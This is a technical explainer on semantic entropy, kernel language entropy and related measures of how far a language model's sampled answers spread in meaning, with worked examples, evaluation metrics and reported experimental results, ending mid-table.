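# Kernel, embedding and nearest-neighbor measures of how far a language model's sampled answers spread in meaning

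## Sampled answers, meaning clusters and what a hard partition discards

Kernel, embedding and nearest-neighbor measures of semantic spread are used to estimate how likely a language model is to be wrong about a question when the right answer is not available. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Each measure takes several sampled answers to one question, usually about ten, and turns their differences in meaning into a number.

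The usual point of comparison is semantic entropy (SE), which sorts the sampled answers into clusters of identical meaning and computes the entropy of the clusters. This is a hard partition, because it treats any two answers as either the same in meaning or different. The newer measures instead use a graded similarity, usually a number between 0 and 1, for how close two answers are in meaning. They include kernel language entropy (KLE) and semantic nearest-neighbor entropy (SNNE), which both contain SE as a special case, as well as semantic density (SD) and several statistics of embedding vectors.

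Sampling can expose only some errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may instead give the same wrong answer every time, and no measure of spread will detect that error.

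### Why meanings and not strings

The simplest measure of spread ignores meaning and takes the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for whole answers. The probability $P(s)$ of an answer $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The entropy, $-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)$, is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

Entropy over strings counts different wordings of the same meaning as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, gives an example. A model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1), and the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives 0.9 of its probability to one city.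 Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

### Clusters by two-way entailment

Adding up probabilities by meaning requires a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, and they test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. They used DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the models whose answers it compares. They put the question in front of each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing.

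The clustering is greedy. The first answer opens a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if the classifier finds that it and the cluster's first member entail each other, and otherwise opens a new one. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand on each of two question-answering datasets, the classifier matched their labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95% on CoQA (questions about a passage). Agreement fell to 61% when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, to 1.5, because many of the answers were then nonsense. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and, for sentence-length answers, tested entailment with the general-purpose model GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa.

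Suppose the $n$ sampled answers $s_1,\dots,s_n$ to a question $x$ fall into $M$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_M$. Semantic entropy is then

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p(C_k)\log p(C_k),\qquad p(C_k)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_k}\tilde P(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde P(s_j\mid x)}.$$

Here $\tilde P$ is the length-normalized likelihood of an answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Without that normalization a long answer would count for almost nothing, since every extra token multiplies in another factor below 1. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the step has some empirical success and little theory behind it. (The 2023 paper has a different estimator, an average of log-probabilities over the clusters. Later work uses the formula above, which is from 2024.)

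SE is a white-box measure: it needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not always expose. Discrete semantic entropy (DSE) is the black-box version, which needs only the text. It replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the sampled answers:

$$\mathrm{DSE}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{|C_k|}{n}\log\frac{|C_k|}{n}.$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that DSE and SE detect errors about equally well, but DSE tends to underestimate entropy. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used SE from 100 samples as the best available estimate of the true value. They found that DSE from ten samples was lower on average, because ten samples miss some of the rarer meanings. This bias comes from the small sample, and graded measures usually use only about ten answers too.

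### Two sets of answers with one entropy

Take an invented question, "Where was the meeting?", and four sampled answers: "Paris", "in Paris", "near Paris" and "Oslo". Call them set A. Set B has "Rome" in place of "near Paris". The similarities in set A are:

| Set A | Paris | in Paris | near Paris | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| in Paris | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| near Paris | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
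| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In set B, "Paris" and "in Paris" again have similarity 1, and every other pair of different answers has 0.

A meeting near Paris need not have been in Paris, so a strict judge puts "near Paris" in a cluster of its own. Both sets then have clusters of sizes 2, 1 and 1, and for both

$$\mathrm{DSE}=-\left(\tfrac12\log\tfrac12+\tfrac14\log\tfrac14+\tfrac14\log\tfrac14\right)\approx 1.04\ \text{nats}.$$

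SE gives the same 1.04 if the model assigns all four answers equal likelihood. But three of the four answers in set A place the meeting in or around one city, while the answers in set B name three different cities, one of them twice.

### Three losses

The first thing a hard partition discards is the distance between clusters, which is the difference between A and B. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that hard clusters separate "apple" from "granny smith" exactly as strongly as from "house". It compares two hypothetical models whose ten answers fall into three clusters each, with matching probabilities. One model's clusters are unrelated and the other's are closely related, but SE is the same for both. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) had already made a similar objection to counting clusters, because "Olympia" and "Greece",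 as answers to a question about Zeus's city, are neither the same nor completely different.

Similar answers should not always be treated as nearly equivalent, however. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ by one letter, and a similarity function could easily score them near 1, but one of them is the wrong answer, so the partition correctly separates them. Whether the distance between clusters is useful depends on the question and on the judge.

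The second loss is the spread within a cluster, which *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) lists next to the distance between clusters. With the strict judge, set A loses no such spread, because the two answers in its only cluster with more than one member have similarity 1. A more lenient judge that accepts 0.8 as the same meaning merges "near Paris" into the Paris cluster. The cluster sizes become 3 and 1, DSE drops to 0.56, and the calculation ignores the difference between "near Paris" and "Paris". Both losses occur because the judge has to round 0.8 to either 0 or 1, and rounding to 0 gives nearly twice the DSE that rounding to 1 does.

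Farquhar and colleagues report a real example, a question about the launch date of BSkyB's digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The judge put these in separate clusters, so semantic entropy was high and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "Paris", "in Paris", "near Paris" and "Oslo", and a judge accepts "Paris" and "in Paris" as equivalent, and "in Paris" and "near Paris", but not "Paris" and "near Paris". If "Paris" comes first, "near Paris" is compared with it, rejected, and put in its own cluster, and the DSE is 1.04. If "in Paris" comes first, "Paris" and "near Paris" both join its cluster, and the DSE is 0.56. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it is not noticeable in practice because the equivalences they inspected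 were mostly clear-cut, which is plausible for trivia answers of a word or two.

The third loss occurs when no two answers share a cluster. Each cluster then holds $1/n$ of the answers, so DSE equals $\log n$ whatever the answers are, which is 1.39 for four answers and 2.30 for ten. Ten summaries that each differ in one detail get the same score as ten summaries of ten different things. SE still varies with the likelihoods, but it becomes an entropy over individual strings, which clustering was meant to avoid.

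How often every sample lands in its own cluster, giving a constant score, depends on the length of the answers. In the TriviaQA experiment of Kuhn and colleagues, ten samples formed on average only 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that newer models write longer answers. On five question-answering datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words and Phi-3-mini 4.9, against 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B on the SQuAD dataset, the rank correlation between answer length and number of clusters was 0.83. These answers are still short, and the prompt demanded brevity, so the constant score is a bigger worry for summarization and translation, where every output is a full sentence or so.

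Hard partitions are still used. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the clusters and the entropy and changes only how answers are grouped, using the distance between their embeddings.

### Embeddings and kernels

An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a neural network called a text encoder assigns to a text. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is their cosine, the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

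Graded similarities can come from embeddings, or from the NLI model if one keeps its probability of entailment instead of reducing it to a label. Lin and colleagues average the probabilities for the two directions to get one number per pair. Word overlap takes the least computation but is the crudest measure. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts, so "Paris" and "in Paris" score only 1/2.

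A kernel is a similarity function with one extra property. For any items $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any real weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is symmetric and satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j} K(x_i,x_j)\,w_i\,w_j\;\ge\;0,$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all the items.

This means it must be possible to give each item a vector so that the similarity of two items is the inner product of their vectors. The double sum is then the squared length of a weighted sum of vectors, which is never negative. Equivalently, the matrix of similarities has no negative eigenvalues, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without otherwise changing it. KLE computes an entropy from these eigenvalues, which is defined only if none of them is negative.

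The tables for sets A and B meet the condition, but the inconsistent judge's table from the last example does not. With weights 1, −1 and 1 on "Paris", "in Paris" and "near Paris", the double sum is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. No three vectors can produce that table, because if the first equals the second and the second equals the third, the first must equal the third. Raw similarity scores can also fail the condition.

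### Measuring whether a score finds errors

Researchers usually sample about ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the uncertainty score. They then sample one more answer at a low temperature such as 0.1 and mark it right or wrong against a reference answer. A good score is high when that answer is wrong.

SE and DSE are question-level scores, which give one number to the whole set of samples, while answer-level scores give each answer its own number. Lin and colleagues object to using question-level scores to predict whether a particular answer is right, and answer-level scores did better in their experiments. In set A, for example, "Paris" and "Oslo" both get the DSE of 1.04, although three of the four samples refer to the Paris area.

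The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a score no better than chance has 0.5. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for SE and 0.691 for the entropy over strings, which is the main evidence that comparing meanings works better than comparing strings. Among questions where every sample forms its own cluster, DSE always equals $\log n$, so all the scores tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

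AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, fits a system that declines to answer when it is uncertain. One rejects the most uncertain answers first, records the accuracy of the rest, and averages over all rejection rates. (Farquhar and colleagues abbreviate it AURAC.) Suppose a model answers five questions and a score ranks them, from least to most uncertain, as right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, since five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer are in the correct order. The accuracies are:

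| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Perfect ranking (oracle) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The AUARC of 0.80 is hard to interpret alone, because a random score already gets 0.60, the model's plain accuracy. A better model would lift the AUARC of every score, good or bad. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) removes that dependence. In the form that Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use, it is

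$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}},$$

where each AUC is the area under a rejection curve. Here it comes to (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.87 − 0.60), about 0.75. Random ranking gives 0 and the oracle 1.

PRR also works when quality is measured by degree, as with a translation's overlap with a reference, so it is common in summarization and translation. It was still the main metric in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). Some experimenters compute it over only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the first 50% of rejections, on the ground that nobody would deploy a system that rejects more than half of its questions. PRR values from the half curve and the full curve are not comparable.

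## Kernel language entropy: the von Neumann entropy of a similarity matrix

Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from a matrix of pairwise similarities, so nobody has to decide whether "near Paris" means the same as "Paris". Nikitin and colleagues sample ten answers and use an NLI model to label every pair. They use the labels as edge weights in a graph with one node per answer, convert the graph into a kernel with a formula, and take the entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues as the score. The entropy calculation works for any kernel, including the similarity tables for sets A and B.

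### The entropy of the eigenvalues

Take a kernel matrix $K$ over $n$ answers and scale it so that its diagonal sums to 1 (a "unit trace" kernel). The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal, and a kernel has no negative ones. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ therefore form a probability distribution, and KLE is its Shannon entropy:

$$\mathrm{KLE}(x)=-\mathrm{Tr}(K\log K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i,\qquad 0\log 0=0.$$

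The name "von Neumann entropy" comes from quantum mechanics, where a unit trace kernel describes a system that could be in any of several states. Nikitin and colleagues suggest thinking of each answer as a mixture of pure meanings in the same way, but the calculation doesn't depend on the analogy.

For set A ("Paris", "in Paris", "near Paris", "Oslo"), dividing the similarity table by 4 gives a diagonal of four quarters. The eigenvalues are 0.684, 0.25, 0.066 and 0. "Oslo" has nothing in common with the other answers, so it keeps an eigenvalue of 0.25 to itself. "Paris" and "in Paris" have identical rows, which produces the 0. The remaining 0.75 splits into 0.684 for what the three Paris answers share and 0.066 for how "near Paris" differs from the other two. The entropy is

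$$-(0.684\log 0.684+0.25\log 0.25+0.066\log 0.066)\approx 0.79.$$

For set B, with "Rome" in place of "near Paris", the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The entropy is 1.04, the same as DSE. KLE therefore gives different scores to two sets of answers that DSE scores equally.

Changing the similarity between "near Paris" and the two Paris answers shows how the score responds to a graded judgement:

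| Similarity of "near Paris" to the Paris answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLE of set A | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

With a hard partition, the entropy jumps from 1.04 to 0.56 when the judge starts to accept the answers as equivalent. KLE falls smoothly between the same two values, but not linearly. Raising the similarity from 0 to 0.5 lowers the entropy by only 0.09, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers the entropy by 0.23. The score therefore depends most on how precisely the judge scores answers that are already close in meaning.

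Geometrically, each answer corresponds to a vector, and the similarity between two answers is the inner product of their vectors. *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (2022) proves that the entropy of $K/n$ equals the entropy of the vectors' covariance matrix (the average of each vector's outer product with itself, without subtracting the mean). KLE therefore measures how many independent directions the answers occupy and how evenly they fill them. If every answer has the same unit vector, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If ten answers have perpendicular unit vectors, the entropy is $\log 10$, or 2.30.

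Nikitin and colleagues list three standard properties of this entropy:

- It is 0 when the kernel has only one non-zero entry.
- It stays the same under a change of basis, that is, a rotation of the coordinate system.
- It is concave: a weighted average of several kernels has at least the weighted average of their entropies.

They interpret the one-entry case as a model that gives a single answer. In practice there are ten samples, and if all ten answers are identical, every entry of the matrix is 1/10. A rotation turns this matrix into one with a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the same interpretation applies. Any kernel can be rotated into a diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, so the score can be computed as the Shannon entropy of those eigenvalues.

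Nikitin and colleagues test a mixture of two kernels, $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}=\alpha K_{\mathrm{HEAT}}+(1-\alpha)K_{\mathrm{SE}}$, where $K_{\mathrm{HEAT}}$ uses only the text of the answers and $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ is a kernel whose entropy is SE. Because von Neumann entropy is concave, the mixture's entropy at their default of $\alpha=0.5$ is at least the average of the two kernels' entropies. The mixture is a white-box measure, like SE, while $K_{\mathrm{HEAT}}$ alone is black-box.

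### Semantic entropy as a special case

KLE contains SE, and the proof constructs the kernel that reproduces it. Suppose the answers fall into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_M$, where cluster $C_k$ has $m_k$ members and probability $p(C_k)$. Give two answers in the same cluster $C_k$ the similarity $p(C_k)/m_k$, and give answers in different clusters 0. With the answers sorted by cluster, the non-zero entries form square blocks along the diagonal:

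$$K=\begin{pmatrix}K_1&&0\\&\ddots&\\0&&K_M\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_k=\frac{p(C_k)}{m_k}\,J_{m_k},$$

where $J_m$ is the $m\times m$ matrix of ones.

The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks. The matrix $J_m$ has one eigenvalue equal to $m$ and $m-1$ equal to 0, so block $K_k$ has one eigenvalue equal to $p(C_k)$ and the rest equal to 0. These eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1, so $K$ is a unit trace kernel. Its entropy is $-\sum_k p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$, which is SE. Replacing each probability with the cluster's share of the samples gives DSE.

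Set B's table divided by 4 has this form, with one block of size 2 and two of size 1, so its KLE and DSE agree. The lenient judge's version of set A has one block of size 3 and one of size 1, which give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56.

Under the theorem, for any clustering, some kernel reproduces SE. The kernel in the experiments has a different form, and the theorem doesn't show that it reproduces SE. A more expressive score also isn't necessarily better at finding errors. For example, a kernel that gives KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D a similarity near 1 would hide a disagreement that strict clustering exposes.

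### From entailment labels to a graph

Similarity tables like the one for set A don't come for free. Nikitin and colleagues get theirs from DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, the same kind of classifier that SE uses for clustering. It labels each pair of answers in both orders. They score entailment 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and add the scores for the two directions. The result, $W_{ij}$, is the weight of the edge between answers $i$ and $j$:

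| Labels in the two directions | Edge weight |
|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | 2 |
| entailment, neutral | 1.5 |
| neutral, neutral | 1 |
| entailment, contradiction | 1 |
| neutral, contradiction | 0.5 |
| contradiction, contradiction | 0 |

This is a coarser grading than the word "kernel" might suggest. The classifier's probabilities are gone by this point, because only the most likely label counts, and a pair can have just five weights. (A variant that keeps the probabilities is one of several design choices in their comparison.)

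Still, the weight of 1.5 covers a common case that a hard partition handles badly, where one answer adds a detail to the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not vice versa. The strict two-way test puts them in separate clusters, as happened with the BSkyB question, while the graph connects them strongly.

Nikitin and colleagues show this with a question from Natural Questions about who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism in geology. Llama 2 70B Chat credited James Hutton in every sampled answer they display. One answer was only his name, and others added his nationality, his century, his book or a definition of the principle. The clustering treated only two of the answers as equivalent, so SE was high even though the answer was correct, while KLE was lower. They found the example by looking for questions that the two scores ranked very differently, so it shows how the scores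 can differ but is little evidence of how often that matters.

KLE still inherits the classifier's mistakes, because a formula that takes $W$ as its input can't recover an agreement that the classifier missed. Nikitin and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which DeBERTa agreed with human raters 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 87% of the time. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe KLE as a judge that compares answers and a formula that summarizes the comparisons, and they argue that the judge is the weak part. They found that NLI classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence saying the same thing.

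### Why the labels need a heat kernel

Scaling $W$ and taking its entropy directly can fail. Adding the two directions makes $W$ symmetric, but it can still have negative eigenvalues, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. For example, the inconsistent judge's table of ones and zeros for "Paris", "in Paris" and "near Paris" has eigenvalues 2.41, 1 and −0.41. This can happen because the classifier classifies each pair separately, so nothing keeps its results for three pairs consistent.

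Nikitin and colleagues avoid the problem by going through the graph Laplacian. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entry $D_{ii}=\sum_j W_{ij}$ is the total edge weight at answer $i$. The Laplacian is $L=D-W$. For any numbers $u_1,\dots,u_n$ attached to the answers,

$$\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}\,u_i u_j=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2\;\ge\;0,$$

because no edge weight is negative. So $L$ has no negative eigenvalues. An answer's similarity to itself cancels out, since it appears in both $D$ and $W$.

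The Laplacian measures dissimilarity, so it has to go through one more step to become a similarity. The heat kernel is

$$K_t=e^{-tL},$$

where $t>0$ is a scale that the user chooses. The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and changes each eigenvalue $\mu$ into $e^{-t\mu}$, which is positive whatever $\mu$ is. The heat kernel is therefore always a kernel, however inconsistent the classifier's labels are. If the inconsistent judge's ones and zeros serve as edge weights, the Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. At $t=0.3$ the heat kernel has eigenvalues 1, 0.74 and 0.41.

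The name comes from the equation $\partial u/\partial t+Lu=0$, which describes heat spreading over the graph. If one unit of heat starts on answer $i$ and flows along the edges, faster along heavier ones, $K_t(i,j)$ is the amount on answer $j$ at time $t$. Two answers with no edge between them can still exchange heat through a third answer, so the kernel also captures indirect similarity.

For set A, suppose the classifier finds that "Paris" and "in Paris" entail each other, that "near Paris" is neutral to both, and that "Oslo" contradicts all three. The edge weights among the Paris answers are then 2, 1 and 1, and the Laplacian (rows in the order "Paris", "in Paris", "near Paris", "Oslo") is

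$$L=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&-1&0\\-2&3&-1&0\\-1&-1&2&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $t=0.3$, a unit of heat that started on "Paris" has 0.51 still there, 0.29 on "in Paris" and 0.20 on "near Paris". None reaches "Oslo".

The kernel still needs a unit trace. Nikitin and colleagues use

$$K(i,j)\;\leftarrow\;\frac{K(i,j)}{n\sqrt{K(i,i)\,K(j,j)}},$$

which sets every diagonal entry to $1/n$. The resulting KLE is 1.25 for set A and 1.31 for set B. The order is the same as with the similarity tables, but the gap has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.06, because $t=0.3$ gives heat little time to spread among only four answers.

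*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), which applies KLE's construction to the candidate words at each step of a model's output, instead divides the whole matrix by its trace. The two scalings agree when the diagonal entries are equal but can otherwise give different scores. Suppose the labels split the answers into clusters, with full agreement inside each one and contradiction between them, and $t$ grows until heat has spread evenly within every cluster. The scaling of Nikitin and colleagues then gives DSE, while dividing by the trace gives $\log M$, which depends on the number of clusters but not their sizes. For set B the two limits are 1.04 and 1.10.

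Real graphs rarely split so cleanly. A single neutral label between two clusters connects them, and on a connected graph the entropy falls to 0 as $t$ grows, regardless of what the answers mean. Nikitin and colleagues therefore warn against large values of $t$, and their default is 0.3.

They also test the Matérn kernel,

$$K_{\nu\kappa}=\left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}I+L\right)^{-\nu},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\kappa$ sets the scale and $\nu$ the smoothness. It changes each eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Laplacian into $(2\nu/\kappa^2+\mu)^{-\nu}$, which is again always positive. As $\nu$ grows, the eigenvalues approach those of a heat kernel with $t=\kappa^2/2$, up to a common factor. For small $\nu$ they shrink much more slowly as $\mu$ increases. The Matérn kernel is more flexible but has an extra parameter to set, and the heat kernel did best overall in their comparison of designs.

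### Ten answers with equal edge weights

Ten answers that all stand in the same relation to each other give a heat kernel one can work out by hand. If every edge has weight $w$, the Laplacian of $n$ answers has one eigenvalue equal to 0 and $n-1$ equal to $nw$. Before scaling, the heat kernel for ten answers therefore has the eigenvalues

$$1\quad\text{and nine copies of}\quad e^{-10tw}.$$

The diagonal entries are equal, so both scalings divide by the sum, $1+9e^{-10tw}$. At $t=0.3$:

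| Relation between every pair | $w$ | $e^{-10tw}$ | KLE | KLE / log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entail each other | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 1.5 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.050 | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| Neutral one way, contradiction the other | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.10 | 0.91 |
| Contradict each other | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 1 |

When all answers contradict each other, the graph has no edges and KLE reaches its maximum of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, the same as DSE with ten clusters. DSE would also be 2.30 for the ten mutually neutral answers, since none of them entails another, while KLE is 1.30. KLE thus distinguishes ten summaries that differ in detail from ten that contradict each other, as it was designed to.

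When all the answers agree, the entropy is 0.15 rather than 0, because the nine small eigenvalues are not exactly zero. Dentan and colleagues derive the same two extremes and say the entropy of a fully connected graph is close to zero for any non-negligible $t$. But it is close to zero only if $t$ times the number of nodes is large. In their setting, where the heaviest edge has weight 1, ten fully connected nodes would have an entropy of 1.30 at $t=0.3$ and below 0.01 at $t=1$.

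The floor doesn't harm AUROC if every question has the same number of samples, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But it makes scores from different sample sizes incomparable. At $t=0.3$, four identical answers have a KLE of 0.75, five times the value for ten identical answers, even though the model was just as consistent. Dividing by $\log n$ doesn't fix this, since 0.75 is still more than half of the maximum, $\log 4$. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, applies that division by default, uses $t=0.3$, and scales the diagonal to $1/n$ (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy*).

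The Matérn kernel has a much higher minimum. With Nikitin and colleagues' defaults, $\nu=1$ and $\kappa=1$, ten answers in complete agreement score 1.68 and ten neutral ones score 1.99. The maximum is still 2.30.

The choice of Laplacian can also erase the distinction between agreement and neutrality. Nikitin and colleagues' parameter search included both $L$ and a normalized Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the total edge weights of the two answers involved. When all edge weights equal $w$, $w$ cancels out of the normalized version, so ten answers that all agree get the same score as ten that are all neutral. The normalized version reflects only how edge weights vary within one set of answers. LM-Polygraph uses the unnormalized $L$.

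### A version over clusters

Nikitin and colleagues also define KLE-c, which first clusters the answers as SE does and then builds the graph over clusters. The edge weight between two clusters is the sum of the label scores over all pairs of answers from one and the other:

$$W_{ij}=\sum_{s\in C_i}\sum_{s'\in C_j}f\big(\mathrm{NLI}(s,s'),\mathrm{NLI}(s',s)\big),$$

where $f$ combines the labels for the two directions. The rest is the same, with $M$ clusters in place of $n$ answers. The matrix is smaller, which makes it cheaper to process and easier to inspect. Someone who wants to know why a question got a high score can look at three clusters and the links between them.

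KLE-c keeps the distance between clusters but discards the spread within each cluster, one of the losses that motivated graded similarity. SE is a special case of KLE-c in which the kernel is diagonal with the cluster probabilities as its entries, since every block then has size 1.

The heat kernel over clusters doesn't reduce to SE by itself, however. The scaling gives every cluster a diagonal entry of $1/M$, however many answers it has. For set B, with three clusters that contradict each other, the entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10, and the double count of "Paris" has no effect. Cluster probabilities have to be included separately, and some of the variants that Nikitin and colleagues tested add or multiply in the SE kernel to do this. Dentan and colleagues also combine probabilities with similarity by multiplication. Their entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one candidate or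 if all the candidates have the same meaning.

### The original test

Nikitin and colleagues tested KLE in 60 scenarios, running twelve models on each of five datasets. The models were Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests). These models are now several generations old. The datasets were TriviaQA and SQuAD (general knowledge), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), BioASQ (biomedicine) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". The models answered without the accompanying passage, except on SVAMP, where the problems can't be solved without it.

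As usual, they computed the scores from ten samples and marked one low-temperature answer as right or wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct did this by comparing the answer with the reference. Its labels matched those of human raters in 90 of 100 cases, so roughly one label in ten may be wrong, which makes differences between all the scores harder to detect.

The experiments compared KLE with SE, DSE, the entropy over strings, P(True) and embedding regression. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model gives to "true". Embedding regression trains a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether an answer is correct.

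Their main result is a set of win rates, the share of scenarios in which one method has a higher AUROC than another. For KLE with the heat kernel they are:

| Heat-kernel KLE against | All 60 | 30 instruction-tuned | 30 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| DSE | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Embedding regression | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

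A win rate of 0.62 or more over 60 scenarios is significant at the 5% level under the paper's binomial test, which treats the scenarios as independent. But they share five datasets and six underlying models, so they provide weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would. A win rate also counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. The figures for embedding regression include four scenarios in which it failed to train and got a score of zero.

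KLE's advantage over SE comes almost entirely from instruction-tuned models, where it almost always beat SE. On base models it won exactly half the time. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that base models have better calibrated token probabilities, which SE can use and heat-kernel KLE can't, and that instruction tuning damages them. Their data fit this explanation, since DSE, which ignores token probabilities, beat SE in 93% of scenarios on instruction-tuned models. For base models they recommend $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$, which adds the probabilities back, but it beat SE there in only 60% of scenarios. The finding is still useful because people mostly use instruction-tuned models, but part of the gain on them may come from dropping unreliable probabilities and not from graded similarity. Comparing heat-kernel KLE with DSE removes this ambiguity because neither uses probabilities, and KLE won 90%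 of those scenarios on instruction-tuned models and 63% on base models.

For these win rates, Nikitin and colleagues chose the kernel parameters using separate validation questions. With fixed default parameters, heat-kernel KLE beat SE in 68% of all scenarios instead of 72%, and its win rate against DSE stayed at 77%.

For the two largest instruction-tuned models they also report each AUROC, with error bars from 1,000 random resamplings of the questions:

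| Model and dataset | SE | P(True) | KLE, heat kernel | KLE, $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | | | | |
| BioASQ | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
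| TriviaQA | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| **Falcon 40B Instruct** | | | | |
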